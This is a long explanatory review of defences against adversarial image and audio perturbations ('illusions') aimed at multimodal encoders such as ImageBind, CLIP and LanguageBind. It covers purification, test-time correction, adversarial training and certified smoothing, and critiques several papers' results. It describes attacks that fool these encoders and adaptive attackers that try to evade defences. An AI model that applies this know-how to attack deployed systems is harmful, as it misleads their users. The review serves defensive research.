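In the paper's headline result, the defence raises an illusion's similarity to the clean photo's own embedding from 0.11 to 0.82. The introduction says the similarity is to the correct text label, which can't be right because genuine photos average only 0.29 with their labels in ImageBind. The results table also gives untreated clean photos a similarity of exactly 1, which shows that they are being compared with their own embeddings.

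### What the vote adds and what it costs

Akbarian and colleagues give a formula for how the vote reduces the risk. If an illusion survives one reconstruction with probability η, the chance that it survives in more than half of N reconstructions is

Σₖ C(N, k) ηᵏ (1 − η)ᴺ⁻ᵏ, summed over every k greater than N/2

Here C(N, k) is the number of ways to choose k of the N reconstructions. With ten reconstructions and η at 10%, the result is about 0.015%, or one in 7,000.

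This calculation assumes that the ten reconstructions fail independently, which is unlikely because they all come from the same altered image. A perturbation that survives one pass through the VAE may survive most of them. The most common label can also win without a majority, and with 1,000 possible labels, three of the ten votes might be enough. The formula therefore overestimates how well the defense works against an attack designed to survive the VAE.

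The paper reports that the VAE adds less than 2% to the total processing time, comparing its 0.3 seconds with 18.28 seconds for the encoder, generator and classifier. This figure leaves out the vote. As Akbarian and colleagues describe the method, the application has to process each reconstruction, so ten versions require about ten times the usual computation. A company could run them in parallel to save time, but it would still have to pay for the extra computation.

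The reported compute figures for the two generative models are also inconsistent. The main paper lists 0.3 seconds for the VAE and 0.11 seconds for the diffusion model, but the supplement lists over nine times as many operations for the diffusion model as for the VAE. The supplement's ranking is more plausible, since a diffusion model removes noise in repeated steps.

Voting also works only for outputs that can be counted, such as labels, since ten generated pictures or paragraphs have no obvious majority. When Akbarian and colleagues tested generated text, the descriptions of treated illusions stayed much closer to the true label than to the target. Additional versions made little difference in that test, so a single pass may be enough for some uses.

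### Did the defence face a serious attack?

The results so far come from illusions made without knowledge of the VAE. Akbarian and colleagues also tested an attacker who had access to it and searched for images whose reconstructions would match the target. Without the VAE, the attack generally reached a similarity of 0.8 in fewer than 1,000 steps. With it, no attempt reached 0.8, and most were still below 0.19 after the maximum of 3,000 steps.

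They conclude that the defence effectively prevents illusions even if the attacker uses the VAE in the search, but the trial can't support a claim that strong. They explain the result by saying that the VAE disrupts the flow of gradients, and when gradients are disrupted, a failed attack is weak evidence of security. A VAE is an ordinary neural network without JPEG's hard rounding, so it isn't obvious why its gradients should be unusable. The VAE may remove almost everything that an attacker could use, or the attack may have been poorly tuned to it.

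Running the attack with no limit on changes to the image could help to tell these apart. The attack should then always succeed, because the attacker could turn the photo into a picture of the target. If it failed, the search would be at fault. Akbarian and colleagues do not report this check.

The trial also seems to have covered only part of the defence. The paper describes a search through the VAE but mentions neither the vote nor any averaging over the VAE's random versions. The vote could make an attack harder, while averaging could help the attacker find perturbations that survive most versions. Elsewhere, the paper describes an attacker who can't optimise through the generative model at all. The main results fit that weaker attacker. The defence's strength against an attacker who knows how it works is still uncertain.

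### Removing the perturbation with noise

Diffusion purification adds random noise to an image, then removes it with a diffusion model. The noise masks the perturbation, and the model restores an ordinary-looking picture. Too little noise leaves the attack working, but too much erases the picture's content. DiffPure (2022) adds the same amount of noise to every image.

Fu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion-based Cumulative Adversarial Purification for Vision Language Models*, adjust the amount of noise to each image. Their method, DiffCAP, adds noise in small steps and encodes the image after each one. It stops when two successive embeddings have a similarity of at least 0.96, then removes the noise. They chose the 0.96 threshold by comparing 100 clean images with attacked versions and finding the point at which both groups were equally stable.

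They tested the method on image captions written by LLaVA, an open language model that accepts images. The scores below measure agreement with human captions for photos from MS COCO, and higher is better. The attacks only tried to make the captions wrong.

| Defence | Unaltered photos | Attacked, 2/255 | Attacked, 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 115.5 | 4.0 | 3.1 |
| Trainable JPEG layer | 113.3 | 106.4 | 77.2 |
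| DiffPure | 106.5 | 108.4 | 105.0 |
| DiffCAP | 120.4 | 119.6 | 116.9 |

DiffCAP almost completely undid these attacks. It took about 1.1 seconds per image in a similar test, compared with 2.3 for DiffPure. Either delay is short for a chatbot, but the delays would add up for a search engine that encodes millions of images.

Purification can also erase real detail. When LLaVA answered questions about writing in unaltered photos, its accuracy fell from 37% to 28% with DiffCAP and to 21% with DiffPure. Small letters are probably hard to restore once noise has covered them. *CoDefend* (2025), which proposes another diffusion purifier, treats poor image quality as a drawback of DiffPure.

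Fu and colleagues support their method with a proof that enough noise restores the correct label. In simplified form, the standard deviation σ of the noise must satisfy

σ > 2‖δ‖ / (Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂))

Here ‖δ‖ is the length of the perturbation vector. The encoder must give the correct label to at least a fraction p₁ of noisy copies of the clean image, and any other label to at most a fraction p₂. The function Φ⁻¹ converts these fractions into positions on the normal curve.

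The proof is correct, but it doesn't explain the results. Suppose an attack changes all 150,528 values in an image by 2/255, so that ‖δ‖ is about 3.04. Even if p₁ is 99% and p₂ is 1%, the proof requires noise with a standard deviation of about 1.3 times the full range of pixel values. No encoder could recognise a photo under that much noise. DiffPure's usual setting corresponds to about 0.13 times the range, assuming pixel values run from −1 to 1, as is normal in diffusion models. DiffCAP typically uses less. The proof covers the worst possible perturbation of a given length. Purification probably works with much less noise because the perturbations in these tests were fragile.

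### Can an attacker get past diffusion purification?

Fu and colleagues also tested DiffCAP against attackers who knew about it, at a bound of 8/255. One attack replaced the purifier's gradient with a simple approximation, and a second also averaged over the random noise. With DiffCAP, LLaVA's captions of MS COCO photos scored 122 for unaltered photos, 116 under the first attack and 115 under the second. The defence did worse with OpenFlamingo, another open model, whose score on Flickr30k photos fell from 64 without attack or defence to 51 with DiffCAP under the first attack.

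This is a better test than the VAE trial, because the attacks were designed for defences with randomness and unusable gradients. But there are signs that the attacks weren't at full strength. Averaging over the noise should strengthen an attack on a random defence, yet it weakened the attack in four of the eight combinations of model and dataset. The differences were small and partly due to chance, but a well-tuned attack should have shown a clearer benefit.

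These attacks were also untargeted. Fu and colleagues separately tested DiffCAP on the targeted attack by Zhao and colleagues, which alters a photo to imitate a picture generated from the target sentence. The average similarity between a chatbot's answers and that sentence was 0.73 under attack, 0.47 after purification and 0.42 for clean photos. Purification removed most of the effect, but the attacker did not know it was being used.

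### Defences built for CLIP

Purifying an image takes a second or more, but some newer methods for CLIP are much faster. They make a correction while the encoder processes the image, and they don't change its training. *Backdoor as Probe* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares several of these methods.

TTC adds a small counter-perturbation that moves the image's embedding away from its current position. This can be enough to dislodge the embedding if an attack has put it in an unstable place. TTE combines the results for several transformed copies of the image. R-TPT also combines several views, and it adjusts the wording of the labels for each image.

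Wang and colleagues' own method, BaP, first tries to detect an attack. It uses a backdoor, which is normally a hidden change that makes a network respond to an attacker's secret trigger. In BaP, the defender installs the backdoor, and the trigger is the average change that attacks cause in one of CLIP's inner layers. If an image produces a strong response, BaP adds a counter-perturbation of up to 4/255 to move the image away from its current embedding and back towards the usual pattern for clean images.

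| Defence | Correct, unaltered | Correct, attacked at 1/255 | Correct, attacked at 4/255 | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.6% | 1.0% | 0.0% | 3 ms |
| TTC | 55.0% | 24.5% | 0.6% | 34 ms |
| TTE | 63.2% | 23.7% | 11.5% | 5 ms |
| R-TPT | 63.3% | 51.2% | 28.4% | 176 ms |
| BaP | 61.1% | 52.3% | 35.3% | 4 ms if clean, 57 ms if attacked |

The first two results columns are averages over 16 datasets. The 4/255 column covers six datasets of everyday objects and uses a stronger attack. On the other datasets at 4/255, R-TPT did clearly better than BaP, with 43% against 17% on fine-grained categories such as car models.

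The paper describes BaP as up to 5.7 times faster than R-TPT when half of all images are attacked. On clean images, which make up nearly all traffic for most services, BaP is about 47 times faster.

At 16/255, the usual perturbation bound for illusions, the fast defences barely helped. Wang and colleagues applied three of them to images from M-Attack and FOA-Attack, which alter a photo so that its embedding matches that of a chosen picture, and then captioned the results with LLaVA. With captions of clean photos scored at 100, the attacks reduced the scores to 21 and 19. BaP raised them to 25 and 24, TTC was slightly less effective, and ET3 made the captions worse.

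One reason is the size of the perturbation, since a correction of up to 4/255 can't cancel a change four times as large. Another may be that M-Attack uses random crops, which probably makes the perturbation less fragile. Such an attack could resist a defence it wasn't designed to evade.

Wang and colleagues also tested an attacker who knew about BaP and tried to avoid triggering its detector. At 1/255, accuracy on ImageNet fell from 39.6% to 27.2%. Without BaP it would have been close to zero, so the defence still helped. But the attack used only ten steps, and its published objective doesn't account for the correction step, so a more thorough attacker could probably lower accuracy further.

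### The conflicting results for CrossFire

*Adversarial Attacks to Multi-Modal Models* reports that none of these treatments has much effect on its CrossFire attack, which imitates a generated picture of the target. The target was "A huge tiger" and the perturbation bound was 16/255.

| Treatment of the altered photo | Generated pictures show a tiger | Generated texts mention a tiger |
|---|---|---|
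| None | 98% | 87% |
| Doubling the size | 97% | 87% |
| Halving the size | 97% | 85% |
| Random rotation | 97% | 86% |
| JPEG | 91% | 79% |
| Diffusion model | 87% | 75% |

This contradicts the other experiments, in which JPEG compression cut the attack success rate to 5% for classification and 0% for image generation. The attacker's knowledge can't explain the difference, because CrossFire wasn't designed to survive compression either.

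The scoring was lenient, with only ten animals to choose from, but unaltered photos never counted as tigers, so lenient scoring can't explain a success rate of 91%. The strength of the JPEG compression, which the paper doesn't state, could matter, because a high quality setting changes an image very little. But light compression wouldn't explain why a random rotation of up to 180 degrees had almost no effect, when milder changes ruined the illusions in the other two studies.

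Imitating a picture may produce a sturdier match than imitating a sentence. M-Attack's results fit this idea, but DiffCAP's success against Zhao and colleagues' attack counts against it, because that attack also imitates a generated picture. Using a single target adds to the uncertainty, since tigers may be unusually easy for the generators to produce.

On balance, the evidence suggests that compression and purification stop ordinary illusions. The supporting evidence is less independent than it looks, because Akbarian and colleagues used images from Zhang and colleagues. Testing both kinds of illusion under the same compression, at a stated quality, could resolve the conflict.

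The CrossFire paper also includes a rare test of a defence for sound. It used a diffusion model to clean AudioCaps recordings that had been altered, with a bound of 0.05, to match "A tiger is barking". The share of generated pictures that matched the target fell only from 94% to 89%, and the share of texts from 86% to 81%. Given the doubts about the paper's image results, this is weak evidence that purification fails for sound. The other defences in this section were tested only on images. A natural next step would be to test audio compression, such as MP3, on altered recordings.

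## Can the encoder itself be made resistant?

Retraining an encoder on attacked inputs makes it much harder to mislead with small perturbations. In the best result for a many-modality encoder, accuracy on ImageNet photos attacked with perturbations of up to 4/255 rose from 3% to 57%. Retraining often reduces accuracy on ordinary inputs somewhat, and researchers have mostly tested it by counting errors of any kind, so its effect on targeted illusions is uncertain. Mathematical guarantees that don't depend on the application also exist, but they are still too weak to rule out illusions.

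### Training on attacked images

In adversarial training, the computer attacks each training image and then adjusts the encoder to handle the attacked version correctly. In symbols, it looks for the encoder θ that achieves

min over θ of the average of [ max over δ of L(θ, x + δ) ], with every value of δ between −ε and ε

The inner maximum is an attack that searches for the perturbation that maximizes the loss L, and the outer minimum is ordinary training. Perturbations computed for an earlier version of the encoder may no longer work, so training normally computes new ones at every step. With three attack steps per image, this takes about four times as many gradient computations as ordinary training.

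The two best-known versions for CLIP use different losses. Chengzhi Mao and colleagues introduced TeCoA (text-guided contrastive adversarial training) in 2022. It needs labelled photos. If tₖ is the embedding of the k-th label and t_y that of the correct one, the loss is essentially

L = −log ( exp(cos(θ(x + δ), t_y) / τ) / Σₖ exp(cos(θ(x + δ), tₖ) / τ) )

One defence trains the encoder with the contrastive loss used to train CLIP, but replaces each original photo with an attacked one. Lu (2025) points out in *RLBind* that the encoder learns to resist attacks on one set of labels but gets worse at other material.

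FARE (fine-tuning for adversarially robust embeddings), which Christian Schlarmann and colleagues introduced in 2024, needs no labels. It keeps a frozen copy θ₀ of the original encoder and uses the loss

L = ‖θ(x + δ) − θ₀(x)‖²

Training therefore keeps the embedding of an attacked photo near the original embedding of the clean one. Because δ can be zero, the loss also keeps clean embeddings near their original positions, so existing applications can usually use the retrained encoder without changes.

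In the earlier three-number example, an attack moved the dog photo's embedding from (2, 1, 2) to (−1, 2, 2), where "car" scored 0.89 and "dog" 0.78. TeCoA would adjust the encoder until "dog" scored higher again. FARE would adjust it to move the embedding back towards (2, 1, 2), without using either label.

FARE's loss also limits how far an attack can change the similarity to any text. For every text embedding t,

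|cos(θ(x + δ), t) − cos(θ₀(x), t)| ≤ 2 ‖θ(x + δ) − θ₀(x)‖ / ‖θ₀(x)‖

If an image's original embedding has length 1 and the attacked one stays within 0.05 of it, the image's similarity to any text, including one the attacker chose, can change by at most 0.1. FARE trains the encoder to keep this distance small, so it is in principle well suited to stopping illusions. But training only makes the distance small for the photos and attacks it used, and a new photo or a stronger attack may produce a larger one.

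Zhang and colleagues expected adversarial training to make multi-modal encoders much less accurate, but they did not test this. They argued that paired data are scarce and that the training could erase small differences between embeddings that some tasks depend on.

### Adding a small network to a frozen encoder

In *Adversarial Robustness for Unified Multi-Modal Encoders via Efficient Calibration*, Liao, Ren and colleagues (2025) first measured how three unprotected encoders perform under attack. They used AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks, and counted any wrong label as a success for the attacker. The table shows how often the encoders still chose the correct label.

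| Encoder and input | Unaltered | Attacked, 2/255 | Attacked, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageBind, photos | 73.1% | 3.0% | 0.1% |
| ImageBind, sounds | 57.1% | 6.9% | 1.2% |
| ImageBind, thermal images | 80.0% | 17.5% | 15.4% |
| LanguageBind, photos | 75.4% | 7.0% | 0.3% |
| LanguageBind, sounds | 94.7% | 10.9% | 0.7% |
| LanguageBind, thermal images | 80.3% | 21.3% | 16.2% |
| UniBind, photos | 82.9% | 4.0% | 0.3% |
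| UniBind, sounds | 70.6% | 7.7% | 1.5% |
| UniBind, thermal images | 72.9% | 8.9% | 0.2% |

At a perturbation bound of 2/255, UniBind's accuracy on 3D shapes fell from 71.8% to 0%, while sounds kept a larger share of their original accuracy than photos did in all three encoders. Liao and colleagues describe both sounds and 3D shapes as especially vulnerable, but these results support that only for 3D shapes.

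Retraining an encoder takes a lot of compute, so Liao and colleagues left it unchanged and trained a small extra network, called a head, to correct its embeddings. The head first learned to reproduce the embeddings of unaltered inputs, then to correct those of attacked inputs. Training took less than three hours on one gaming graphics card for most modalities. The team compared three losses: one similar to FARE's, one similar to TeCoA's, and a contrastive loss that pulls clean and attacked inputs of the same class together.

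The reported results cover only heads on UniBind, and the gains for photos were small. At 8/255, the contrastive loss raised accuracy on ImageNet from 0.3% to 5.3% and left accuracy on unaltered photos almost unchanged. The loss similar to TeCoA's reached only 4.7% and lowered accuracy on unaltered photos from 82.9% to 63.8%.

The thermal results look far better but are suspicious. With the loss similar to TeCoA's, the system labelled 98.6% of thermal images correctly under attack at 8/255 and only 74.5% of unaltered ones. An attack on the complete system should never raise accuracy, because the attacker can always leave an image as it is. Accuracy on 3D shapes also rose under attack, from 31.0% to 61.5%.

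The likeliest explanation is that the test perturbations were aimed at UniBind alone, and that Liao and colleagues did not compute new ones for UniBind with the head. They computed the training perturbations in advance but don't say how they made the test ones. With only two thermal labels, "person" and "background", a head could do very well on such a test by recognising attacked images and reversing UniBind's answer. The figures fit this closely:

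| Bound | UniBind alone: wrong label | UniBind with head: correct label |
|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 91.1% | 93.0% |
| 4/255 | 98.4% | 97.6% |
| 8/255 | 99.8% | 98.6% |

If this explanation is right, the small gains for photos are probably overstated too, since an attacker who knew about the head could target the whole system.

Any head is also limited because it receives only the embedding. If an attack gives a photo of a bus the same embedding as a genuine photo of a dog, the head has to treat the two photos alike. Liao and colleagues acknowledge that an unchanged encoder may not be enough if an attack distorts its embeddings badly.

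### Retraining LanguageBind

Lu retrained LanguageBind itself, in two stages. The first applies FARE to the encoders for images, sound, thermal images and video. The second uses labels, with a classification loss for both clean and attacked inputs. It also adds a term that penalises differences between their scores:

(1/C) Σᵢ (sᵢ − sᵢ′)²

Here C is the number of labels, sᵢ is the clean input's score for the i-th label, and sᵢ′ is the attacked input's score for the same label. A label an attacker wants to promote is therefore supposed to keep its original score.

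The table shows accuracy on ImageNet after training with attacks at 4/255. Lu retrained every parameter in some versions and used LoRA in others, which trains only a small set of added parameters and takes less compute.

| Version of LanguageBind | Unaltered | Attacked, 2/255 | Attacked, 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 74.1% | 9.1% | 2.8% |
| FARE, LoRA | 76.0% | 38.1% | 21.1% |
| RLBind, LoRA | 77.4% | 51.6% | 33.0% |
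| FARE, all parameters | 76.9% | 59.2% | 49.1% |
| RLBind, all parameters | 83.2% | 69.1% | 57.5% |

These gains are much larger than those from added heads, and accuracy falls as the attack gets stronger, as it should. FARE with all parameters retrained did better under attack than RLBind with LoRA, so the amount of retraining apparently matters more than the new method. The new term for score differences also contributed little. Removing it lowered the LoRA version's accuracy under attack by 2.1 percentage points at 2/255 and 0.4 points at 4/255.

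These tests can't support Lu's conclusion that RLBind doesn't sacrifice generalisation, because the second stage trained on the same categories, though with different examples. Running that stage on clean photos alone raised accuracy on clean photos to 80.2%, so the labels probably explain the improvement over the original encoder. RLBind could still be worse than the original on categories outside its training.

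FARE's results on unaltered photos are also odd. With LoRA, accuracy was 70.6% after training at 2/255 and 76.0% after training at 4/255. Stronger attacks during training usually reduce this accuracy more, and FARE uses no labels that could offset the loss.

Results for the other modalities were mixed. At 4/255, RLBind with LoRA raised accuracy on attacked video from 0.1% to 32.6%, but on attacked sounds only from 14.3% to 18.0%. Accuracy on attacked thermal images rose from 21% to 85%. Lu sampled ten examples per class in the second stage, so the thermal test apparently had only 20 images, and 85% would be 17 of them.

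### Robust encoders in language models

The best evidence that an encoder can resist attacks without losing much accuracy comes from models that combine images and text. *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (Malik, Naseer and Khan, 2026) tests LLaVA with several different image encoders, attacking the whole system with access to all its parameters. The table shows results for the strongest attack, at 8/255. Caption scores again measure agreement with human captions.

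| Image encoder | Captions, unaltered | Captions, attacked | Questions, unaltered | Questions, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 100.3 | 1.1 | 54.6% | 0% |
| CLIP retrained with FARE | 87.6 | 13.0 | 48.5% | 14.2% |
| ViT-B/16, attack-trained on ImageNet only | 54.3 | 7.3 | 36.6% | 10.1% |
| AdvXL-G | 85.7 | 34.4 | 45.8% | 22.4% |
| AdvXLCLIP-L | 96.1 | 41.6 | 51.9% | 25.9% |

AdvXLCLIP-L is the same size as the CLIP encoder in the first row, but its developers used attacked images throughout its training on a huge collection of web photos and captions. AdvXL-G had similar training, then further adversarial training on ImageNet labels.

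Making the encoder robust with FARE clearly reduced LLaVA's accuracy on unaltered photos, especially on questions that required reading text, where it fell from 42.9% to 31.0%. With AdvXLCLIP-L, accuracy on those questions fell only to 39.0%. This partly supports Zhang and colleagues' expectation that adversarial training would erase useful detail, but it also suggests that large-scale training can avoid most of the damage.

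Malik and colleagues argue that FARE does worse because it has to stay close to CLIP's original embeddings. That is plausible, but FARE was also retrained only on ImageNet, while AdvXLCLIP-L was trained on far more varied data. A fair test would require training both methods on the same images.

They also tried adversarial training on LLaVA's later stages, leaving the image encoder unchanged. With ordinary CLIP, the caption score for unaltered photos fell from 100.3 to 54.8, accuracy on questions fell from 54.5% to 36.5%, and performance under the strongest attack stayed close to zero. With AdvXLCLIP-L, the same training raised the caption score under attack from 41.6 to 43.5 and accuracy on questions from 25.9% to 30.2%, while the caption score for unaltered photos fell modestly, from 96.1 to 92.1.

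The failure with CLIP fits the limit on added heads, because a later stage can't recover information that the encoder has lost. But retraining the robust encoder along with the later stages lowered the caption score under attack from 43.5 to 35.1. Malik and colleagues conclude that it is better to leave an already robust encoder unchanged while training the later stages.

ImageBind's sound and thermal encoders were trained to match the embeddings of one particular image encoder. If developers replaced it with an encoder like AdvXLCLIP-L, which has a different embedding space, they would have to retrain the sound and thermal encoders. FARE is designed to avoid this by keeping the old space.

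### Would these encoders resist illusions?

None of these experiments altered an input to match an attacker's chosen target in a retrained encoder's shared embedding space. Liao's team and Lu both counted errors of any kind. Some of the attacks in AutoAttack aim at particular wrong labels, but only to find an error of any kind.

In the closest test, Malik and colleagues tried to make LLaVA produce a specific caption. They used 25 photos with three target captions each and ran every attack for 10,000 steps. With ordinary CLIP, the attack succeeded almost every time. FARE gave partial protection at a perturbation limit of 4/255 but mostly failed at 8/255, while AdvXLCLIP-L resisted the attack much better. This is encouraging, but the attack targeted the language model's output rather than trying to match a sentence's embedding.

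Tests that count any error still give an upper bound on how often illusions succeed, because labelling a dog photo "car" is an error whether or not the attacker wanted "car". The best version of RLBind mislabelled 42.5% of photos at 4/255, including those it would have got wrong anyway. A targeted attack of the same strength could therefore succeed on at most 42.5% of them, compared with 100% for the original illusions on ImageBind at that bound. The actual rate would probably be lower, since a specific label is harder to produce than any wrong label.

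This reasoning applies only to classification at the bounds Lu tested. The usual bound for illusions is 16/255, four times as large.

### What could a guarantee promise?

Certification goes further than adversarial training by trying to prove that no attack within a given limit can succeed. For a classifier, a certificate is a guarantee that no perturbation shorter than R can change the label of a particular image. The length of a perturbation is usually √(Σ δᵢ²), where δᵢ is the change to the i-th value, so it depends on how many values change and by how much.

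The main method for large networks is randomised smoothing. It adds random noise to many copies of an image, classifies each copy and returns the most common label. *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025) gives the guaranteed radius as

R = σ Φ⁻¹(p)

where σ is the standard deviation of the noise, p is the probability that a noisy copy gets the winning label, and Φ⁻¹ again converts p into a position on the normal curve. If σ is 0.5 and p is 90%, R is 0.64. The guarantee works because a short perturbation barely changes the overall distribution of noisy copies. In practice, p is an estimate from a finite sample. The calculation in *Position* (2025) therefore uses confidence limits, which makes the guarantee very likely to hold instead of certain.

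An encoder doesn't output a label for certification to protect, so Zhang and colleagues concluded that certification couldn't be applied directly without choosing a task. A guarantee for an encoder would have to be that inputs within distance δ of each other have embeddings within distance γ of each other. The right γ depends on the application, because telling two car models apart requires finer distinctions than telling a dog from a car.

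Xia, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Feature-Space Smoothing*, offer a guarantee of this kind. (They note that others had already extended smoothing to embeddings in 2021 and 2022.) Their method averages the embeddings of many noisy copies. Let c be the average cosine similarity between the noisy copies' embeddings and the clean image's embedding. For any perturbation no longer than r, the attacked image's averaged embedding has a similarity to the clean embedding of at least

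2 Φ( Φ⁻¹((1 + c)/2) − r/σ ) − 1

If c is 0.9 and σ is 0.5, the guaranteed similarity is about 0.75 for a perturbation of length 0.25 and falls to 0.5 at a length of about 0.49. The guarantee covers every target an attacker could choose, in any modality, and its proof doesn't depend on the application.

Ordinary encoders are too sensitive to noise to benefit much from this. With σ at 0.5, CLIP's similarity was guaranteed to stay at or above 0.5 only within an average radius of 0.10. Xia and colleagues raised the average radius to 0.455 by adding a network that removes noise from the image and another that corrects the embedding. SigLIP 2's average radius was slightly larger, at 0.514.

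These are very small perturbations. Changing all 150,528 values in an image by 1/255 gives a perturbation of length about 1.52, more than three times CLIP's radius of 0.455. A perturbation of length 0.455 could change only about 9% of the values by 1/255 each. The white-box attack on ImageBind succeeded on 93% of photos when it could change every value by 1/255.

The protection clearly works beyond the radius guaranteed by the proof, but it fails well before perturbations reach a length of about 24, the maximum under a 16/255 limit. Xia and colleagues also attacked the protected CLIP encoder with full access to it, trying to push each image's embedding away from its original position. At a perturbation length of 2, or about 1.3/255 per value if spread evenly, 98% of images still had a similarity of at least 0.5 to their clean embeddings. This fell to 58% at a length of 4 and 5% at a length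 of 8.

### How similar is similar enough?

A guaranteed similarity of 0.5 sounds substantial, but it leaves plenty of room for an illusion. If an attacked embedding has a similarity of γ to the clean one, and the clean one has a similarity of a to the target, the attacked embedding's similarity to the target can be as high as

γa + √((1 − γ²)(1 − a²))

This is the upper end of a range that Xia and colleagues derive. With a at 0.09, the ImageBind average for a photo and a random label, the formula gives:

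| Guaranteed similarity to the clean embedding | Highest possible similarity to the target |
|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.91 |
| 0.80 | 0.67 |
| 0.95 | 0.40 |
| 0.98 | 0.29 |

The guarantee would have to be about 0.98 to keep an illusion from matching its target more closely than a typical photo matches its own label (0.29). An attack may not reach these maximum values, because the encoder might not produce the necessary embeddings, but a guarantee of 0.5 doesn't rule them out.

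By the formula for the guarantee, the 0.98 level is possible only if an image's noisy copies have an average similarity above 0.98 to the clean embedding. For an image with CLIP's average radius of 0.455, that average is about 0.89. The published results imply that at most 2% of the test images would get any guarantee at the 0.98 level. Zhang and colleagues had anticipated this difficulty, noting that genuine matches are so weak that even a well-controlled encoder might allow a closer false match.

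A guarantee for a particular search still depends on the items in it. Xia and colleagues calculate how similar the attacked and clean embeddings must be for one caption to stay ahead of another. If the image has similarities of s₁ and s₂ to the two captions, and the captions have a similarity of ρ to each other, the required similarity is more than

√( 1 − (s₁ − s₂)² / (2(1 − ρ)) )

With typical ImageBind values for a photo, its own caption and an unrelated one (0.311, 0.014 and 0.219), the result is about 0.97. If the other caption's similarity to the photo were 0.25, the result would be above 0.99. The same embedding guarantee might therefore protect a search among a few very different captions but be useless in a large collection with many similar ones.

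### Can an encoder be too resistant?

Zhang and colleagues raise a more fundamental objection to certification, extending a 2020 argument by Florian Tramèr and colleagues about image classifiers. If an encoder resists only small perturbations, an attacker can use larger ones (insufficient robustness). But if it resists very large perturbations, it will give similar embeddings to images that people see as different (excessive invariance).

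Their evidence is the pair of images described earlier. One still looks like the original after changes of more than 0.3 of the full range, while the other looks different after smaller changes. A guarantee that covered the first image would also cover the second.

This argument is sound, but it only rules out a perfect bound. A change of 0.3 is about 77/255, nearly five times the usual bound for illusions. The example doesn't show that an encoder with a guarantee at 4/255 would confuse images that look different to people. The conflict may sometimes begin at much smaller bounds, since changes of up to 8/255 made a house look like a road in the informal demonstration described earlier. But those images were unusual and carefully computed, and an encoder that still labelled such an image "house" would cause little trouble in most applications.

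A guarantee at a small bound would still be useful because it would rule out the perturbations people are least likely to notice. If an encoder were provably safe up to 8/255, attackers would need larger perturbations, which people often notice when they look for them.

A small bound would not cover other kinds of change. Shifting a photo sideways by one pixel can change some values at sharp edges by far more than 8/255, yet the photo looks the same. Zhang and colleagues know of no measure of image distance that matches similarity in meaning across all tasks, so a practical guarantee would have to be defined for specific kinds of change. For now, the guaranteed radii for encoders like CLIP are far smaller than the changes at which the trade-off would matter, so the trade-off is not the main obstacle.
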